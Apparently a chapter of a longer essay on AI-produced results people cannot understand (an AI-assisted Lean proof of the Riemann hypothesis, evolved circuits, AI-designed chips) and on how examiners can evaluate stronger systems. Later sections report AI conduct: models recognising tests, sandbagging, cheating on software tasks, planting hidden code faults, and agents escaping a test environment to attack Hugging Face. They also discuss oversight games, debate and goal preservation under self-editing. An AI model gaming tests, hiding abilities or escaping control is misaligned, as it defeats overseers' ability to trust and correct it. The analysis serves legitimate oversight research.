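The main line states that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number other than 1 or a negative even number, that number has real part ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) a meaningless value of about −0.977. The first formal version of the statement left out the exception for 1, which would have made it false if the meaningless value had been 0. Two mathematicians pointed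 out the problem.

An error that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a false statement has no valid proof. Suppose the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis covered only the real numbers instead of all complex numbers. It would still be true, and easy to prove, because the only real zeros of the zeta function are the negative even numbers, which the statement excludes. Every checker would accept the proof, even though the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

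The twenty lines also depend on definitions elsewhere. To know that "riemannZeta" means the zeta function, a reader has to trust the people who examined Mathlib's construction. The release also proves a generalisation to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, and most of those statements are in its own wording. Artificial Wasteland found that two of these statements are true only because they use a strict inequality. If they allowed a real part of exactly 0, actual zeros would be counterexamples.

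A wrong version of the Riemann hypothesis is comparatively easy to spot, because mathematicians have agreed for over a century on what it says. But few of the things people want from machines can be specified in twenty lines.

### How far the reading has got

On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), he put a readable proof about idealised fluids first, a rougher one about real fluids second, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof last.

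At first the proof seemed impossible to shorten. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers used automatic tools to look for code that the final theorem didn't need. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds tools for that argument, and much of it is established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

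On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a new version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. It also passed the checks. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, which someone reading 20 pages a day could finish in about nine weeks.

Lem expected each simpler version of a machine's theory to lose something. Here, the checkers could confirm that the short proof reaches exactly the same conclusions as the long one, but a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Sernau's team also released an edition for human readers, with explanations and a guide, that is about four times as long as the compact one.

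Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines the argument in three parts. The first shows that certain sums over the primes up to x stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small ε, throughout long stretches of arbitrarily large x. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would contradict this bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs zeros on the right of the line with zeros on the left, to exclude both.

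The last two parts use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For x = 10^12, a chain has about a million lifts. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge singled it out as the line that would astonish other mathematicians.

The most detailed guide so far is by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, who describes it on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). His draft of 22 November, written with the help of three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the end of the proof but must rely on Lean for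 its core. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a lecture on it in Cambridge on 1 December.

### A shorter proof from the same autumn

On 6 October, about six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It says that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above some fixed number less than 1. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros with real part arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's system proved that none have real part above 7/8, and a second proof gave 11/12. If x has a thousand digits, the full hypothesis implies that roughly the first half of the digits are correct in the estimate of the number of primes up to x. The 7/8 result guarantees about the first eighth.

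Experts soon worked out how this proof works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Other work followed within days. Liu's *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) enlarged the region known to contain no zeros, and Sang's *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) refined the result. By the end of the month, *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had extended it to other number systems.

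Varying a proof is a good test of whether people can explain it, and Ji (2026) did this in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*. OpenAI's proofs used features peculiar to a number system containing the square root of −3. Ji replaced that system with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers, and replaced sums built from cubes with sums built from fourth powers. The argument still worked, and the proof became shorter, partly because Ji could use a published estimate instead of deriving one. But the new bound, 599/600, is much weaker and excludes a strip one seventy-fifth as wide as OpenAI's.

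The speed of this work makes people's understanding of the proof look somewhat better than it was, since mathematicians can now use AI for the follow-ups too. One of the extensions came from Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Dunn's account is better evidence of understanding, because he could say which ideas the proof combines.

The two Riemann results show that a proof's length and its strangeness are separate properties. A short proof can elude everyone even though it uses only familiar ideas, because nobody has combined them before. A proof can also be far too long to read and still consist mostly of known mathematics. Alpöge's original release was plainly unsurveyable, which is one of the five senses of incomprehension, but nobody has yet found a concept in it that mathematicians lack. The million-step chain is startling, but number theorists can state it in terms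 they already use. People have not read most of the core, so such a concept could still turn up. If it did, there would at least be a precise definition of it in Lean, whereas researchers have no such definitions for the features of a neural network.

### Surveyability since the four-colour theorem

Philosophers have argued about unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, then used a computer to check them all. The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check its work by hand.

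In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) wrote that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable and open to formalisation. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because a computer had produced a certain output, which Tymoczko compared to the result of an experiment. He argued that if they accepted the theorem, they were changing what they meant by a proof.

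Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems in the usual way. Later he announces results whose proofs he says are too long to write down, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own arguments. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but these grounds only support trusting a source and give no mathematical reason for the theorem.

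Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people must be able to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but an argument they cannot survey may still be a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected, also in 1980, that ordinary proofs rest on experience too. Anyone who accepts a long hand calculation assumes that the person who did it made no mistakes.

Lean answers part of Tymoczko's worry. Simon shows no working, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can download Alpöge's proof and run their own checker on it. They then have to trust only the hardware, a few checkers and the twenty lines. Varsity's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* imagines a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Linear A, an undeciphered ancient script, and asks whether anyone would believe it. The comparison makes the real proof sound stranger than it is, because a person who knows Lean can read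 any of its lines, though not all 17 million. Teller's reply also seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's main point, because people who rely on a checker know that the theorem is true without knowing why.

### Whether the explanation will follow

In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede centre their argument on that gap. They wrote the paper after OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and in it they distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, since nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind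 it. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had produced an answer but perhaps not a solution. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* extends their argument to Alpöge's proof.

They acknowledge that an argument that is intelligible but logically incorrect is at least as serious a problem. On the day of Alpöge's release, for example, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

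A readable text can also mislead when it accompanies a checked proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Someone who read the written proof and knew that Lean had accepted "the proof" might think they understood why the theorem was true, when Lean had checked a different argument. For anyone who has to rely on a machine's explanations, this is more worrying than a proof with no explanation.

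Others expect the ideas to emerge. Tao thinks digesting the Riemann proof will take some time, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years, and agrees that 17 million lines of Lean will not satisfy mathematicians. Neither denies that understanding is the aim. They disagree with De Toffoli and Duede partly about whether to call a result a solution before mathematicians understand it, and partly about whether mathematicians will come to understand it.

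The evidence so far favours Tao and Aaronson. Experts unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof in weeks, and the full proof shrank more than two-hundredfold in five days. But people need a reason to do this work. Tao (2026) warned in September that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could contaminate it as a source of further advances, which he thought mattered more than its physical applications. Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) that mathematicians give academic credit for a "motivated explanation" much as they always have for a new proof.

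This is true whether or not humans can in principle understand the proof. Mathematicians can wait years to understand it, since a correct theorem does no harm in the meantime and will not change while they study it. A machine in use could do harm or change before anyone understands it.

### Thompson's circuit

Engineers have no equivalent of Lean for physical devices. They can test a device, but the tests cover only the conditions they try. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex showed how much this matters in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996).

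Thompson used a chip whose connections a computer can reset, and evolved a circuit in one corner of it, using 100 logic cells. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second. He provided no clock to time the signal, which would have made the task easy. The cells respond in billionths of a second, while the two signals stay high for 500 and 50 millionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure times about 100,000 times longer than its parts take to act.

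A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The computer began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five bursts of each tone. It then bred the next 50 strings mainly from those whose circuits best separated the tones, with some random changes. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took about two weeks. By the end, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

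Thompson then looked for the parts that mattered by holding cells at a fixed value, one after another. About two-thirds made no difference. But a few of the others had no wired path to the output, and the circuit still worked worse when they were held fixed. They must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The evolved circuit relied on effects that digital designers treat as faults to suppress, because circuits were selected only for their output.

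Thompson's circuit worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but became unsteady outside it. When he loaded the same design onto another corner of the same chip, its performance dropped, though further evolution soon restored it. Nobody could have predicted these limits from the wiring diagram, because it left out some of the physics that made the circuit work.

Later analysis explained much about the circuit. Thompson and Paul Layzell reported in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999) that within 200 billionths of a second of the end of each input pulse, the circuit's output depends correctly on how long the pulse lasted. Yet they could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse, so they didn't know how it measured the pulse's length. Something in the silicon must have changed slowly without showing up in their measurements.

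Although the circuit had only a hundred cells, few enough for anyone to survey, people lacked a description at the right level because its operation mixed digital logic with the physics underneath. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures at once, and obtained one that worked across those conditions. A tester can therefore discourage designs that exploit quirks of the hardware without understanding them, but only by thinking of the conditions in which they would fail.

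### Instruments and chips designed by AI

A recent instrument design turned out to be much easier to explain. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to design detectors for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Existing detectors, such as LIGO in the United States, split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms and compare them when they return.

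The program started from a large grid of possible lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. It calculated how each setting affected the whole instrument's sensitivity and adjusted the settings together, much as training adjusts a neural network's weights. Adhikari, who has worked on LIGO for decades, recalled that the first designs looked alien, a mess without symmetry. The team removed the parts that did nothing, then spent months working out what the remaining parts did.

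One design sent the light around an extra ring three kilometres long before it reached the sensor. The team realised that this probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that the ideas in the program's designs would have made LIGO 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive had its builders known them. As with the quasi-Riemann proof, the program had used an idea that people already had. The team could explain the design partly because the program worked with idealised components that obey known equations, so the design could not depend on hidden physics.

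Radio chips are a harder case, though their physics is equally well known. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published a method for designing the metal structures that guide signals on wireless chips. Engineers usually combine familiar shapes whose effects they can calculate. The Princeton method divides the area into small squares, each of which can be metal or empty. Even a 16-by-16 grid allows 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77. A neural network trained on simulated examples predicts how a pattern will carry signals of different frequencies. A search then uses those predictions to find a pattern with the desired behaviour.

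The designs look like random blotches. The team built some of them, including an amplifier, and they worked. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand these structures, but that the structures can outperform conventional ones. He has also said that the method sometimes produces faulty designs, which human engineers have to correct.

Any engineer can calculate what such a pattern will do by putting it into a simulator, so it is predictable and small enough to survey. But the simulation provides no short explanation of why this pattern works and a slightly different one does not. An engineer knows which part of a conventional filter to shorten to move it to a higher frequency, but would have to run the search again to do the same with one of these patterns.

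## How to evaluate a mind more capable than its examiners

An engineer who cannot explain one of the Princeton patterns can still measure whether the finished chip amplifies a signal. People can judge many results this way because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. They may therefore be able to evaluate some of what a self-edited mind produces, even if they have no labels for its thoughts.

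### Checking and finding

The factors of 2^67 − 1 are quick to confirm, but when the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903, he reportedly said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". The difference between the time needed to find factors and the time needed to check them grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team split a 250-digit number into two primes of 125 digits each, which would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Multiplying the two primes by hand takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 single-digit multiplications, or a little over four hours at one a second, plus time for the additions.

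Claims that something is absent are harder to check than claims that it is present. A machine that finds a flaw in a program can supply an input that makes the program fail. If it reports that there is no flaw, it has nothing similar to supply, and its examiners may have to repeat the whole search. A machine-checked proof can establish an absence, but only if somebody can state exactly what is absent. Asking whether a powerful system is safe mostly means asking whether certain things are absent, such as hidden aims.

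Checking is also slow when results come late. Examiners need about 150 yes-or-no decisions to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an adviser that is right about 60 per cent of the time from one that is right half the time. Testing these decisions one at a time takes five months if each result arrives within a day, but 1,500 years if each decision is a policy whose effects take ten years to appear. Examiners could try 150 policies at once and finish in ten years, but by then a self-editing adviser might have replaced itself many times.

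Research judgement is hard to check for a different reason. The examiner may need as much skill as the researcher. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra set such a tight limit on how much the models under study could write that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An examiner would need some experience of such experiments to suspect that the limit had caused the failures.

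Even a picture can be hard to check. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a job in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer had to open the model in design software to discover this.

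### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain how people can know something about a mind whose reasoning they cannot follow. A weak player facing a champion can predict with great confidence who will win, but cannot predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could always do so would play as well as the champion.

The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, turns such predictions into numbers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, a player's expected chance of winning is

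p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player rated 200 points below an opponent has a 24 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points below has a 9 per cent chance, or one in 11. The ratings come entirely from the results of past games, so a person who knows only how to recognise checkmate could compile them. They also allow predictions about players who have never met. If A is 400 points below B, and B is 400 below C, then A should beat C about once in 101 games.

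Predicting a result from past ratings requires an outcome that the weaker party can recognise. A weaker chess player can recognise checkmate, but a government that takes economic advice has no equally definite sign of success. The prediction also assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. Ratings would mislead anyone who bet on a champion who planned to let a child win. Similarly, examiners who don't know a machine's goal cannot tell which outcome its ability makes likely. Finally, the ratings must belong to the same player. A chess program's old rating might serve as a rough minimum after it edits itself, but only if none of the edits made it worse at chess.

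### Tests that run out

Researchers usually measure the ability of AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks have known answers or automatic checks, so they rely on the same advantage as factoring. As Pachocki noted, however, it is getting harder to tell how capable the systems are. One reason is that they get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench.

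A perfect test score is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that gets one in 20 questions wrong has about an 8 per cent chance of a perfect score on a 50-question test (0.95^50). The same test could hardly distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, though the difference would matter a great deal if the system ran a power grid.

Examiners can make the test harder. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models now win more than 90 per cent of games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to beat it at all. At the highest difficulty, the best model wins 20 per cent of games and top human players win an estimated 85 per cent, so the game can still measure progress. Games suit this approach because a designer can raise the difficulty and still recognise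 a win.

Another answer is to combine many tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses the values that best fit the equation

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Like Elo ratings, the index can compare models that never took the same tests, and researchers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy. The equation also shows why easy benchmarks stop distinguishing between strong models. With α = 0.2, a model 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2 per cent and one 35 points above it 99.9 per cent, so an extra 15 points of ability raises the score by less than two percentage points.

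A single scale compresses many abilities into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on a version restricted to software engineering, 164 to 167. Neither model is simply better, just as neither the parrot nor the octopus is in Kelly's example. The ranking therefore depends on which tasks the examiners choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and left out fields such as government. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on their test despite being bad at software engineering.

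Examiners can also misjudge which tasks are hard for a machine. The Center for AI Safety found that freelance jobs that take a person longer are not generally harder for a machine, though people tend to assume they are. Current models finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A self-edited mind might have an even stranger mix of abilities, so its success on tasks that people find hard would be poor evidence that it could do tasks they find easy.

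### Comparing machines with professionals

Some researchers have replaced exam questions with real work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The 240 projects range from architecture to animation and took people 28.9 hours on average, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

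Part of this rise may come from more generous test conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. When the Center for AI Safety tested Claude Fable 5, which succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, it allowed $150 and up to 24 hours, and added a second agent to criticise the work. These changes make the later scores a better estimate of what a model can do, but they also make the models' improvement look larger than it was.

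The success rate cannot measure how far a machine exceeds the professional, because any result at least as good as the professional's counts as a success. The index also has an Elo scale, based on which of two machines' results the evaluators prefer. That scale could extend above the human level as long as the evaluators could tell which result was better. Scale Labs notes that the index leaves out projects that need long-term evaluation, which are the slowest to check.

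Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do and grades the results by hand. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research, with about as much background as a new employee would get and one attempt at each. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to replacing anyone, since they may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result.

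In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next versions. The two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable met 82 per cent of the task requirements and Astra met 65 per cent. The 17-point gap may be partly chance because there were so few tasks, but it is large enough to show that the index misses something that matters at work. Kan and colleagues, using different tasks, ranked the same two models in the opposite order.

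Hand grading works at Epoch because its staff can do the tasks themselves, so they recognise a cluttered chart or a badly planned experiment. Their list of requirements describes what a competent employee would produce. A system that produced something better in an unfamiliar way could lose marks. The list also can't measure any improvement beyond meeting every requirement.

### When the system knows it is a test

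A system that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, a possibility the discussion so far has assumed away. A few tests that it fails to recognise will rarely reveal the difference. Suppose a system would do something harmful in 10 per cent of certain situations, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95 per cent of tests. Examiners would see harm in only 0.5 per cent of trials, and in 100 trials they would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. They can make tests more realistic or study records of actual use, but a more capable system is also likely to notice smaller clues.

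A system may also do less than it can. A correct answer to a hard problem is good evidence of ability, but a wrong answer might mean the system cannot solve the problem, lacked the right tools or held back. Examiners can try to tell these cases apart by giving it better tools, or by training it briefly on similar problems and rewarding correct answers. If its score jumps after very little practice, it probably had the ability already. But examiners have to know which answers to reward, so this training works much better for factoring than for economic policy.

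High scores can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. A model that exploits the scoring rule has shown some ability, but not the one the examiners meant to measure.

### Letting machines argue

Since 2018, researchers have proposed ways for a weak judge to supervise a stronger system by having the stronger system do most of the checking. In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Suppose, for example, that one AI states the total of a million numbers and another says the total is wrong. The first must then give a total for each half of the list. The judge checks that these add up to the original claim, and the second AI picks the half that it says contains the error. They split that half in the same way, and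 after 20 rounds only one number is left, which the judge can look up without having to add up the whole list. Whenever a total is wrong, the total for at least one of its halves must also be wrong, so the second AI can trace the error to a single number. If the original total is right and the first AI answers honestly, the last number will be correct and the second AI will lose.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the inventors of debate proved that with perfect play it lets a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. That class almost certainly includes problems whose solutions the judge could not check alone. But real debaters are imperfect, and few arguments divide into parts as neatly as a sum does. An honest critic may be sure that a long argument is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. A 2025 version, prover-estimator debate,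 comes with mathematical conditions under which debates that repeatedly split a question into parts remain reliable.

A related approach, decomposition, divides a task into parts small enough for people to check, with no opponent to show them where to look. Its weakness is that small chances of error add up. If people have an independent 99 per cent chance of judging each of 100 steps correctly, they have only a 37 per cent chance of judging all of them correctly. A critic reduces this problem by directing the judge to the step that most needs checking. Neither approach helps much with faults in how the parts combine.

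### How large a gap can a judge bridge?

Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this, then related skill at each game to general ability. They measured general ability with ratings based on people's votes between two models' answers. If two models' ratings differed by 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11.

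They then calculated what would happen if people bridged the gap in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Adding steps makes each one more likely to succeed but gives the process more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer wins 10 times out of 11 against a system of equal general ability, general ability helps both sides equally, and people want to oversee a system 800 points stronger than they are. By the Elo formula, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps succeed 50 per cent of the time each, or 25 per cent together. Four steps raise the total to 33 per cent, but eight lower it to 27 per cent, and no number of steps makes oversight reliable in this example.

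The results for the four games, using the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points, were as follows.

| Game | What the overseer had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a deliberate hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

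Debate did best, succeeding about half the time, but a judge could do about as well in a single debate by tossing a coin. In chess, a gap of 400 points separates a strong club player from an international master, while the best programs are rated at least 700 points above any human. Engels and colleagues found that the success rates fall further for stronger systems.

The details are a little more encouraging. In one set of debates, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, and more capable judges did better. In the coding game, stronger models planted more successful faults mainly because they more often wrote a program that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. But the models were from early 2025 or before, the escapes were role-play, and the debaters were assumed to be real opponents, whereas two capable systems might cooperate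 to deceive the judge.

### A judge that nobody can evaluate

If people cannot judge a system's work, they may ask another AI to do it. The Center for AI Safety tried this with freelance projects, building an AI judge that opened both the machine's work and a professional's and decided whether a client would accept the machine's. The team set the judge's strictness so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched that of human evaluators, about 3 per cent, and then used it on two newer models.

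| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers compare versions. It was poor at deciding whether any version was good enough, which is the decision that matters before people rely on a system. Its setting had also failed as soon as the models improved, so a judge matched to one version of a self-editing system might be wrong about the next.

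The team discovered the error only because people had graded the same work. They attribute it to the judge's weakness at using professional software, which the models it was judging shared. Adding more judges helps only if their weaknesses differ. If three judges each miss 10 per cent of faults, only 0.1 per cent of faults will get past all three when their errors are independent, but up to 10 per cent will when the judges learned from the same data and miss the same faults.

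A system can also adapt its work to the judge. In the Center's tests of the newer models, the worker agent revised each project until the critic agent was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, but human evaluators still rejected 84 per cent of Fable 5's projects. A critic's approval is weaker evidence of quality once a system has revised its work to satisfy that critic, so people need a separate judge to measure how much the work has improved.

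People can test a judge without understanding it by planting faults in good work and counting how many it finds. This again relies on checking being easier than finding, because whoever planted a fault knows where it is. But the test covers only faults that people can think of, so a judge could find every planted fault and still miss a kind that only a machine would produce.

In machine-checked mathematics, a small program checks each proof, and people can read that program themselves instead of needing another judge to check it. An AI judge is usually another large network, which people can't read in the same way, so they have reason to trust its approval only as far as they have tested it against results they could check themselves.

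## From incomprehension to catastrophe

A machine can be incomprehensible and harm nobody. Alpöge's unread proof does nothing on a disk, and the worst Thompson's circuit could do was confuse two tones. To conclude that an incomprehensible self-edited mind would be dangerous, someone has to add four premises:

1. The system acts in the world, instead of only producing results for people to check.
2. Its aims may differ from what people want.
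3. People cannot tell whether they differ.
4. People cannot correct the system in time.

An aim, in this sense, is whatever outcome a system's choices tend to bring about. It implies no feelings and no hostility.

Incomprehension makes bad aims harder to detect and correct, but it doesn't produce them or give a system the power to act on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 90 per cent chance of being able to act widely and a 20 per cent chance of having seriously wrong aims. If its aims are wrong, there is a 50 per cent chance that people miss the problem, and then a 50 per cent chance that they fail to correct it. The risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 4.5 per cent. If nobody could understand the system at all, both 50 per cent chances would become certainties and the risk would rise to 18 per cent, which is four times as high and the most that incomprehension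 could make it.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using one such multiplication for every route to disaster. For example, a person can tell an obedient system to do harm, which doesn't require the system's aims to differ from that person's.

### How well the added premises hold

Kahn reports that, weeks before Pachocki published his essay, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure. He also expects some to pursue their own objectives and to enlist people by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them.

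The same incident is evidence that an AI's aims can differ from the ones its developers intended. Alignment is the effort to prevent this. One common method rewards a model for actions that fit a written set of principles, usually as judged by another AI. Pachocki says this can work very well on average but depends on whether training covered similar situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned. They failed to extend principles to a new situation, which is not evidence of the lasting aim opposed to human interests that most stories of catastrophe assume. Sienicki and Sienicki note that resources and continued operation can help a system achieve many different aims, but that this doesn't mean every capable system will seek them.

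People may be able to detect a system's bad aim even if they can't follow its reasoning. Someone baffled by a chess program's moves still knows that it is trying to win. Unlabelled concepts therefore don't necessarily hide a system's aims, though they remove one way of discovering them. People can still test the system's behaviour, but the tests are weaker if the system recognises them. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors trained on a network's internal activations. People discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after it had begun. Kahn also reports evidence that another swarm had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it, so outsiders may be unaware of a problem that a company knows about.

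Developers have been able to correct failures so far. OpenAI paused some training after the attack, and developers can usually stop a program and restore an earlier copy. These measures would fail if the system had copies elsewhere, if it did its damage before anyone stopped it, or if people depended on it so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

A late correction does not necessarily lead to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and both from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all meaningful influence over the future. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without any accident, as people hand over more authority. But people who delegate do not lose control if they keep the right to decide, have a replacement for the system, and have institutions that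 can change the arrangement.

### Whether aims survive a rewrite

A self-editing system might lose its aims when it rewrites itself, even if people have checked those aims thoroughly and found them good.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent would try to prevent this. Such an agent judges every action, including a rewrite, by its present aims. Let U measure how well the world meets those aims, and let V be some other measure. If two possible successors are equally capable, then normally

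E[U | the successor pursues U] ≥ E[U | the successor pursues V],

where E is the average result the agent expects. An agent that loves books would refuse a change that made it enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy what it now values. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its aims that it never expected to use, and one that wanted others to believe its threats might make itself want to carry them out.

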